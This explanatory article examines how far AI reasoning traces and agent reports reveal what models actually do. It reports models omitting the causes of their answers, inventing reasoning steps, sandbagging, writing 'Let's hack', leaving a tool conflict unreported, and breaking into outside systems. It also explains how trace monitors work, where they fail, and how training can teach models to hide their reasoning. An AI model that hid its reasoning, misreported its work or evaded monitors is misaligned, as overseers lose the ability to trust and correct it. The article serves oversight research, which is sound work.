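Researchers disagree about what these results say about traces in general. Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is not an explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful trace:

- Its steps matter to the answer, so that reversing one would make a difference.
- The answer really depends on the reasoning, which rules out justifications made up afterwards.
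- The trace includes every critical cause.
- The reasoning is sound by normal standards, such as logic. They apply this less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

They do not ask for a record of every internal computation, but they doubt that current models can reliably meet even their weaker standard, because a model processes many things in parallel and a trace is a single sequence of text. In one of their examples, Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a remembered table of approximate sums. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

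Barez and colleagues also think people already rely on traces too much. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and in 21.7% of them, the methods or safety arguments depended on treating traces as an account of the model's actual reasoning. Among medical papers, it was 14 out of 35. In the 2025 version of their paper, they used a simpler count and put the overall share at almost 25%.

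Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short description of a complicated process leaves things out, so a trace that doesn't mention the professor may still describe accurately how the model weighed the options. They repeated the hint experiment with three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80% of traces counted as unfaithful. They then analyzed those traces in other ways.

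They first replaced each trace with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60% for one model, so those traces had been doing some work. They also had models write many traces for the same question, to see whether the hint would eventually come up. They call this measure faithful@k:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n traces. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, that chance came close to 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

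I would expect most readers to find that figure more impressive than it is.

Suppose a question produces 32 traces, of which 4 mention the hint. A reader who sees one trace has a 12.5% chance of learning about the hint. That chance rises to 70% with eight traces and 95% with sixteen, although the model's rate of mentioning the hint stays the same. A model can therefore score 0.9 at k = 16 while mentioning the professor in only about one trace in eight.

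Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out favourable traces. They answer that the score rises steadily with k, but stays almost flat for two subtler hints, one in the question's metadata and one that marks the answer with black squares. Neither point settles the matter, because the score can never fall as k grows, and it stays flat whenever a model almost never mentions the hint. The extra sampling does show that these models can report a professor's influence but hardly ever report that of the black squares.

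Their strongest evidence comes from a third test, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the direct route, they give the model the question with the hint but with the trace it wrote before it saw the hint. To measure the indirect route, they give it the question without the hint, but with the trace it wrote under the hint's influence. In formulas, where p is the probability of the hinted answer:

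direct effect = average of p(hint, old trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = average of p(no hint, new trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, even though the new traces did not mention the professor. This means the traces influenced the answers. But a trace can influence an answer without showing what shaped the trace itself. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. The argument is a real cause of the answer, but a reader still won't learn about the professor from it.

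Their judge was also weak at spotting mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated the first of these tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, but still argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and both sides want researchers to test traces causally.

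Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission doesn't make the rest of a trace false. But a hint experiment counts only cases where the hint apparently changed the answer, so a trace that omits the hint leaves out the apparent cause, which is what an operator investigating the decision is looking for. Some traces also contain made-up steps. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce a 4.

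People also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct. Barez and colleagues still defend holding models to a higher standard, because others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often use traces without any such check.

### When the cause arrives through a tool

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from emails, databases and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked models for an opinion, for example on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. They put the same text, which revealed the side the user favoured, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the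 user.

All 15 open-weight models recorded this less often when the material came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it outright. An agent that reads a support inbox works under both of these less favourable conditions.

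Some of this difference may not reflect concealment. Between 43% and 58% of the answers agreed with the user, depending on the condition, and some of them might have done so without the cue. If models pay less attention to tool results, more of this agreement will be coincidental, and the trace will have no influence to report. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue, but could not eliminate it. They also wrote the tool call themselves, so the experiment doesn't cover how an agent decides which tool to use.

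The retailer can't count on solving this by telling the agent to name its sources. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that the traces disclosed less about the influence of user messages.

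A harness can automatically check whether an agent does what it just said it would do. If the agent writes that it will refund £38 for order 88213, the harness can compare the amount and order number with those in the tool call. This would catch a wrong amount but not a false reason. In the coffee-machine example, the agent issued exactly the two refunds of £70 it had planned, but the reason it gave for them was false.

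### Agents' reports about their own work

Many people who use agents never read the trace, only the agent's final report on what it did and how well it went. These reports can be wrong about the actions or about their results. The action log is much more helpful for checking the actions than the results.

Recent evidence comes mostly from research tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. According to R&D World, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers' complaints included unsupported conclusions. One reviewer thought the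 results clearly came from "post hoc choices", meaning analysis decisions the agent made after seeing the data.

When an agent does competent engineering but draws unreliable conclusions, its supervisors have a problem, because a log full of successful tool calls can make a poor conclusion look well supported. Two papers are a small sample, though, and human researchers overstate their results too. Open-ended research also gives an agent far more room for interpretation than processing a refund does.

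An automated system ran the experiments in the Redwood replication. It left out one of the original study's two question sets. It also wrote instructions that encouraged the judge to call a trace unfaithful when in doubt, although this usually changed the results by less than 1%. Both errors were in the experiment's design, so even an accurate log would have revealed them only to someone who knew what the experiment should have looked like. The replication reports that agents rarely lied about results. The write-up took 22 to 24 of the project's 28 hours, including time spent correcting the system's mistakes and trying to verify its results.

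The retailer could automate much of the checking. Suppose the agent reports at the end of the day that it resolved all 62 complaints and refunded every damaged item. The harness can count the cases in the log, match each refund to the payment service's reference number, and list any complaint with no email or with a rejected refund. If the log shows 59 completed cases, staff know that the report is wrong about three complaints. A person would still need to check whether the items were damaged, for instance by looking at a sample of the photos.

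## How well reasoning traces reveal misbehaviour

The coffee-machine trace included a false reason for the split refund, but it still revealed the plan, which was all staff needed to block it. A trace is more likely to reveal such a plan when the model can't easily carry it out without writing it down.

### Why hard tasks leave more in the trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that traces are likely to show misbehaviour, partly because models often write down what they intend to do even when they don't need to, with lines such as "Let's hack". Training could weaken that habit.

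The other reason is that models need to write out their reasoning for some tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only up the stack. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, so the trace serves as its working memory. People can usually read the trace because the model learned to write from human text.

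Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. A trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some harmful actions take hardly any reasoning. For example, the retailer's agent can issue a duplicate refund with a single tool call. The argument is therefore stronger for elaborate schemes than for simple mistakes.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested it on small open-weight models. In one task, the model read a patient's record and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so it could not have settled on the answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards. They deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the case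 many more times. This gives a lower bound on how often the fact mattered:

minimum share influenced = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, the patient's sex must have mattered in at least 20% of the correct answers. If the traces were informative, it would appear in them as a reason at least that often. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex mattered in at least 19% of correct answers and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" in at least 24%, but either one almost never appeared in the traces as a reason.

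The influence still seems to have passed through the written reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, and inserted the fact only when the model settled on an answer. The effect was then about 7% of its full size for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must have come from small changes to the reasoning that the model did not acknowledge in any single line.

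An earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues found that monitoring was almost perfect when a task required written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues suggest this was because the models had to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor was looking for, whereas a patient's sex can influence many steps without needing a step of its own. This is a hypothesis, and the largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters. If they are right, the retailer can expect a trace to show an agent working out how to spread one refund over several accounts, but not to show that the agent is slightly more generous to customers who write politely.

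### How researchers score monitorability

OpenAI tests monitorability directly, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the company's test data. A second model, the monitor, reads an agent's trace and predicts something about its behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of these tests to 12 models, describes three types:

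- Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- Process tests check whether the trace shows the steps needed to solve the task.
- Outcome tests check whether the trace predicts a property of the result, for example that the agent's code cheats.

The main metric, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is simple:

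g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 20% of harmless runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because its specificity is zero.

Researchers can measure what a reasoning trace adds by running the same test with a monitor that sees only the trace, only the actions, or both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites Baker and colleagues at OpenAI for evidence that reading traces can catch more misbehaviour than watching actions alone. According to Bürger and colleagues, trace monitors have reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks, but results are mixed for sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). Operators would most want the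 trace to help with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake.

A sandbagging test also produced a false alarm about monitorability. During one of OpenAI's training runs, the monitor's score on the test appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide its reasoning. Guan and colleagues attribute the fall to chance. Late in the run, hints had little effect on the model, and many of the answers that the test counted as sandbagging were ordinary errors, so the monitor lost points for failing to flag sandbagging that had not happened.

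OpenAI now uses one part of the samples to decide whether a hint had a real effect and another part to compute the score. With this correction, the later stages of the run have too few usable cases to compute a score. The apparent decline therefore isn't evidence that the traces became less informative, but this test can't show that they stayed informative either.

OpenAI has added results from the full set of tests to its system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It promises to report them for future frontier reasoning models as long as trace monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. For GPT-5.4 it plots the scores against trace length at different levels of reasoning effort, so operators should look at the level they use. They should also expect their own monitors to do worse than OpenAI's, because operators receive only a summary of the trace.

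### What makes traces less informative

Developers can damage traces without meaning to. If a company lowers a model's reward whenever a grader finds something objectionable in the trace, the model can raise its reward by behaving better or by leaving the objectionable part out. A grader that reads only the trace can't tell which happened. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training a model's final answers to look good may also change its traces indirectly, because largely the same weights produce both. Rewarding only correct answers avoids this pressure to look good, but with enough of this training, the traces may drift away from readable English.

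In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This doesn't prove that Claude learned to leave things out of its reasoning, but it makes a trace that shows no misbehaviour less reassuring. Anthropic has since taken some care to avoid the problem. When it added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments, it modified the monitor so that it would not reward models for evading it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

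*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for monitorability made their traces more informative, whether or not their monitorability had previously degraded. Nobody yet knows how much of this improvement would remain after further training.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* finds that models are currently poor at controlling their reasoning traces. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that more advanced models may learn to hide their reasoning.

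A model may also need to write out less of its reasoning. Some experimental designs do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Looped language models, for instance, pass information through the same layers several times, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adapts the existing tests to them. Ordinary models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* says this is already casting doubt on the future of trace monitoring. The necessity argument then applies to fewer tasks, so operators can't assume that a monitor that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

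A summary could leave out a clear warning in the original trace. If it turned "Two refunds of £70 would not need approval" into "Checked the refund policy and issued two refunds", the retailer's monitor would have nothing to flag. But releasing the original traces might backfire, because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, developers would then face legal and reputational pressure to train models to produce traces that look safe.

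### Detection rates of monitors in use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads reasoning traces, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plenty of time to stop an agent, which counts strongly in favour of reading traces. However, OpenAI overhauled its response system after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The claim also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raised alerts every day would also have raised one a day before the breach.

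Axios, citing a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. Anthropic ran the monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 attacks every time, caught 12 only some of the time, and missed 20 in all ten runs. Depending on how often it caught those 12, a single run would detect between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average, which is less than the reported 50%. Repeated runs would help catch those 12.

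Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the monitor's detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be quite different. Axios doesn't say whether the monitor read reasoning traces, so the result doesn't show how much the traces help.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which are now fixed. Three METR researchers later assessed the claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think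 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They had reason to be cautious in their criticism, which makes their doubts about the monitoring more credible.

### Watching actions for gradual drift

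Operators who can't get the original trace still have a complete record of the actions that passed through their harness. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that uses only such a record. It looks for steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider.

The monitor keeps track of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how likely an agent is to move from each level to another at the next step, a model known as a Markov chain. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step. It has a 74% chance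 of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation at the following step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore:

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor estimates the probability separately for each type of task and intervenes when it passes a threshold.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 runs in simulated workplaces, with Claude Sonnet as the agent. It caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 harmless runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of harmless runs.

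However, the type of task could explain all of this success. Across the whole dataset, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. The test set had the same mix. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before it started, and no other runs, would also have caught about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 34 harmless runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that watching the agent's steps adds much.

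The definition of a violation is also crude, because the monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not what the email contained. The retailer's agent routinely looks up customers' orders and emails those customers. If order records count as sensitive, the monitor would classify every properly handled complaint as a data leak.

### How false alarms limit automatic stopping

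Suppose the retailer had a monitor that achieved SafetyDrift's rates on harmful refunds. The agent handles 2,000 cases a day, and 2 of them go seriously wrong. On an average day:

harmful cases caught = 2 × 0.947 ≈ 1.9

false alarms = 1,998 × 0.118 ≈ 236

share of alarms that are real = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 236) ≈ 0.8%

In the SafetyDrift test, 36 of the 40 alarms (90%) were real. More than 99% of the retailer's alarms would be false, even though the monitor is equally accurate in both settings, because only one in a thousand of the retailer's cases contains a violation, compared with more than half of the test runs. The monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates give it a g-mean² of 0.84, so a good monitorability score doesn't rule out this problem.

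If every alarm stopped the workflow, the agent would stop about 238 times a day, nearly always because of a false alarm. Checking each alarm for three minutes would take a person about 12 hours a day, and people who approve a stream of mostly harmless commands already miss most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's new procedure requires responders to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That default is sensible when alarms are rare, but at the retailer a new one would arrive about every six minutes.

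For nine in ten alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one in 9,500 harmless cases. To establish such a low rate with 95% confidence, the retailer would have to run the monitor on nearly 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, whereas Dhodapkar and Pishori had 34 harmless cases.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. A first scan, for signs of internet access, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. Anthropic could tolerate so many flags because each led only to another automated check. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts,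 an error that a more accurate monitor would not have prevented.

The number of false alarms an operator can accept therefore depends on what each alarm triggers. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can be useful if having the model try again takes few resources. The retailer could have each alarm hold one refund until the next hourly payment, which would make about 236 customers a day wait a little longer for their money, whereas freezing the whole payment queue would delay every customer.

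## Testing an explanation by rerunning the agent and examining the model

When an alarm or a complaint is justified, staff need to know why the agent acted as it did. Its reasoning trace gives them only a possible reason, which they can test by changing something the agent read and rerunning the agent. If they have access to the model, they can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

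In another invented case, a customer asks the kitchen retailer to refund a £45 blender that never worked. The agent refuses and gives a missing receipt as the reason in its trace. But the agent has refunded other customers who had no receipt, and someone on the support team notices that many of the refused customers live in one postcode area.

### How to run the test

A counterfactual rerun means running the agent again with one input changed, to see whether that input affects the decision. For the blender, it would go like this:

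1. Fix the model version, the instructions, the tool descriptions and settings such as reasoning effort.
2. Replay the recorded tool results. The harness returns the stored order record instead of querying the database, and it sends nothing to the payment service.
3. Replace the postcode everywhere it appears, including the order record and the customer's email signature, and leave everything else alone.
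4. Run both versions many times, in mixed order.
5. Compare how often the agent refuses.

One rerun proves little because the agent doesn't always decide the same case the same way. Suppose it refuses this customer a refund 62% of the time, whatever the postcode. If staff ran the case once with each postcode, there would still be a 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 24% chance of a refusal with the original postcode and a refund with the other. Staff would then think the postcode had caused the refusal.

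Staff also have to rerun the original version, because last month's refusals may have come from a different version of the model. Even small technical differences can change a model's behavior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward and then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number, but the result apparently did not replicate through the public API that customers use.

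If the rerun uses live tools, the order database may have changed since the refusal, for example because staff refunded the blender by hand, and a test connected to the payment service could pay out real money. Replaying recorded tool results avoids both problems, but the recordings cover only the calls the agent made the first time. If the new postcode leads the agent to look up something else, staff have to supply a plausible result or count that run separately. With a hosted model, it's also safest to start each run from the beginning instead of sending back the old run's encrypted reasoning.

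### What the refund numbers establish

The retailer runs each version 200 times. The agent refuses 124 times with the original postcode (62%) and 62 times with the other (31%), a difference of 31 percentage points. The uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047

95% interval = 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.047 ≈ 0.22 to 0.40

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation of the difference. Yet the traces almost never mention the postcode.

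This shows that the postcode affects the agent's decision about this complaint under these settings. At least half of the refusals with the original postcode depended on it, by the calculation Bürger and colleagues used for thyroid diagnoses: (0.62 − 0.31) ÷ 0.62 = 0.5. Nobody can tell whether the customer's actual refusal depended on the postcode.

The agent still refuses 31% of the time with the other postcode, and the missing receipt may explain those refusals. Staff would have to add a receipt and rerun the test to find out. The result also doesn't show why the postcode matters. The model may associate the area with fraud or treat it as outside the retailer's delivery area. Staff would need to try several postcodes to learn whether the original or the replacement is unusual.

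### Testing many cases

The 400 runs concern one customer, so they can't show how widespread the problem is. For that, the retailer could take 500 past complaints, make two versions of each that differ only in the postcode, and run each version once. Suppose the decision is the same in 445 pairs. In 40 pairs the agent refuses only the version with the suspect postcode, and in 15 it refuses only the other. If the postcode made no difference, the 55 changed decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

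(40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But if staff had tested 20 suspected factors, they should expect about one to pass by chance. A common correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the threshold to about 9.1, and the postcode still passes.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. A language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and wrote the paired versions. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion. When the decision differed between the two versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable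 problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

A reviewer who read either response alone would probably have found it reasonable. The effect is also too small for a test the size of the retailer's to detect. With 200 runs each way, the margin of error can reach 10 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,100 runs each way.

The automated pairs had flaws. One gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the unusual combination of name and religion instead of the religion itself. For about a third of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues report, the 95% interval for the effect includes zero, so the smaller individual results deserve some caution.

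### When nobody suspects a particular input

The retailer was lucky that someone noticed the postcodes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for causes itself. One model reads another model's responses, picks out something odd, and tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt. The most thorough version collects 30 responses to each changed prompt.

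For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a random number function. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. With the original names, Gemma made the error just as often when it saw the function alone, so the investigating model ruled out the surrounding program as the cause.

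In a case similar to the blender one, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, all 30 times. In its trace, Qwen wrote that the show had been a big hit. But when the investigating model moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it only 4 times in 30.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the runs of the model under study. Most of these prompts were short conversations, and a long agent job would cost more to rerun. If each run costs $2, 400 runs cost $800.

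Rerunning only part of a long job may take less computing than rerunning all of it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a free tool that has the agent redo one step and then measures how the range of outcomes shifts. The later steps also run again, so the tool has to separate their effect from that of the chosen step. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes single steps and runs everything that follows. This turned a substantial share of failed runs into successes on four sets of tasks, including programming and medical web searches. Such tests help because the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that did most to cause it, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out.

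Instead of rerunning the agent, staff could ask it whether another postcode would have changed its decision, but Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has special knowledge of what causes its own behaviour. They trained two Qwen models to answer such questions about themselves. The models improved a lot, reaching about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. In a further test, two small models that had received the same training each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

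### Probes

Reruns use only the model's inputs and outputs. Other methods use its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The simplest of these methods is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from activations.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes how to build a probe. Researchers ask the model many yes-or-no questions and record its activations just before it starts reasoning. They average the activations from runs that ended in "yes" and subtract the average from runs that ended in "no", which gives a direction. The more closely a new run's activations align with that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". If the probe predicts well, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

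In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied an agent's decision whether to call a tool. Their probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the model answered, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They then shifted the model's activations along the direction that represented the decision, which flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its reasoning trace instead of resisting it.

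That is fairly good evidence that a trace can be a justification for a choice the model was already leaning towards, but this isn't true of every model and task. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of one decision above a random case of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe scored no more than 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone (0.63). At the end it scored 0.976, so the decision seems to have formed late in that model.

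The late score may also have an uninteresting explanation, which is that the activations by then just contain a copy of what the model has written. A probe shows only that information is present. Ye and colleagues, who also used probes, note that the model may not use it for its answer. It would hardly be surprising if the retailer could read the postcode from its agent's activations, because the agent had just read the order record.

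### Activation patching and attribution graphs

Researchers have to change the information to find out whether the model uses it. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For the blender, they might run the prompt with the other postcode and copy the activations at the postcode into the original run. If refusals fell, those activations would be part of how the postcode affects the decision.

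Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a variant on a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, they replaced the activation with one they had constructed to represent a plan to rhyme with "mouse". Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently wrote "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, although a gentler change to the activation worked about half the time.

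A failed patch is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may use it at another layer or the information may be spread across several tokens. Even a patch that makes one run's activations closely resemble another's may not carry over the behaviour, according to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026).

An attribution graph traces a longer path from the prompt to the answer. Researchers train a replacement model to imitate the original using components that people can interpret, called features, and then map how those features influenced one another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer, "Austin".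 When the researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap makes the explanation convincing, because without it the graph describes only the replacement model, which may produce the same answers as the original model through different steps. Šekrst and Geld add that each graph takes a great deal of human work, so nobody could make one for every refund.

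These graphs have revealed models misdescribing their own methods, as when Haiku added 36 and 59 but described a method it hadn't used. In a test closer to what agents do, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The attribution graph showed that it had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result.

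An operator could have found the discrepancy in the action log, but might reasonably have suspected deception. The graph supports the more innocent explanation that the model relied on its own calculation, though it still failed to report the conflict.

### Turning activations into text

Probes and graphs need specialists to interpret them. In 2026, researchers put a lot of work into methods that describe activations in ordinary English. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

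share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. For three Claude models, the score reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions were useful when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

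But the descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means. Šekrst and Geld object to the training itself, because a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model. Their objection seems right, and it matters most for claims about the model's motives, which nobody can check against the text.

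Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false statements by having a second model reward accurate claims during a brief final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, using 438 cases where it had and 438 where it hadn't. Performance rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the method helped. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

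Karvonen and colleagues found much the same with natural behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools that read activations: an autoencoder of this kind, a tool that lists active features, or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that affected behaviour.

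Some members of the team had developed two of these tools, so they had little reason to want this result. The result doesn't cover patching or other interventions, which the experiment excluded. It also doesn't rule out that the tools help with questions that rerunning the agent can't answer, such as whether a model internally represents its situation as a possible test when its output doesn't mention one.

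Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models which describe activations often do this, and *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found that an oracle answered more readily when given no activations.

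### Who can use each method

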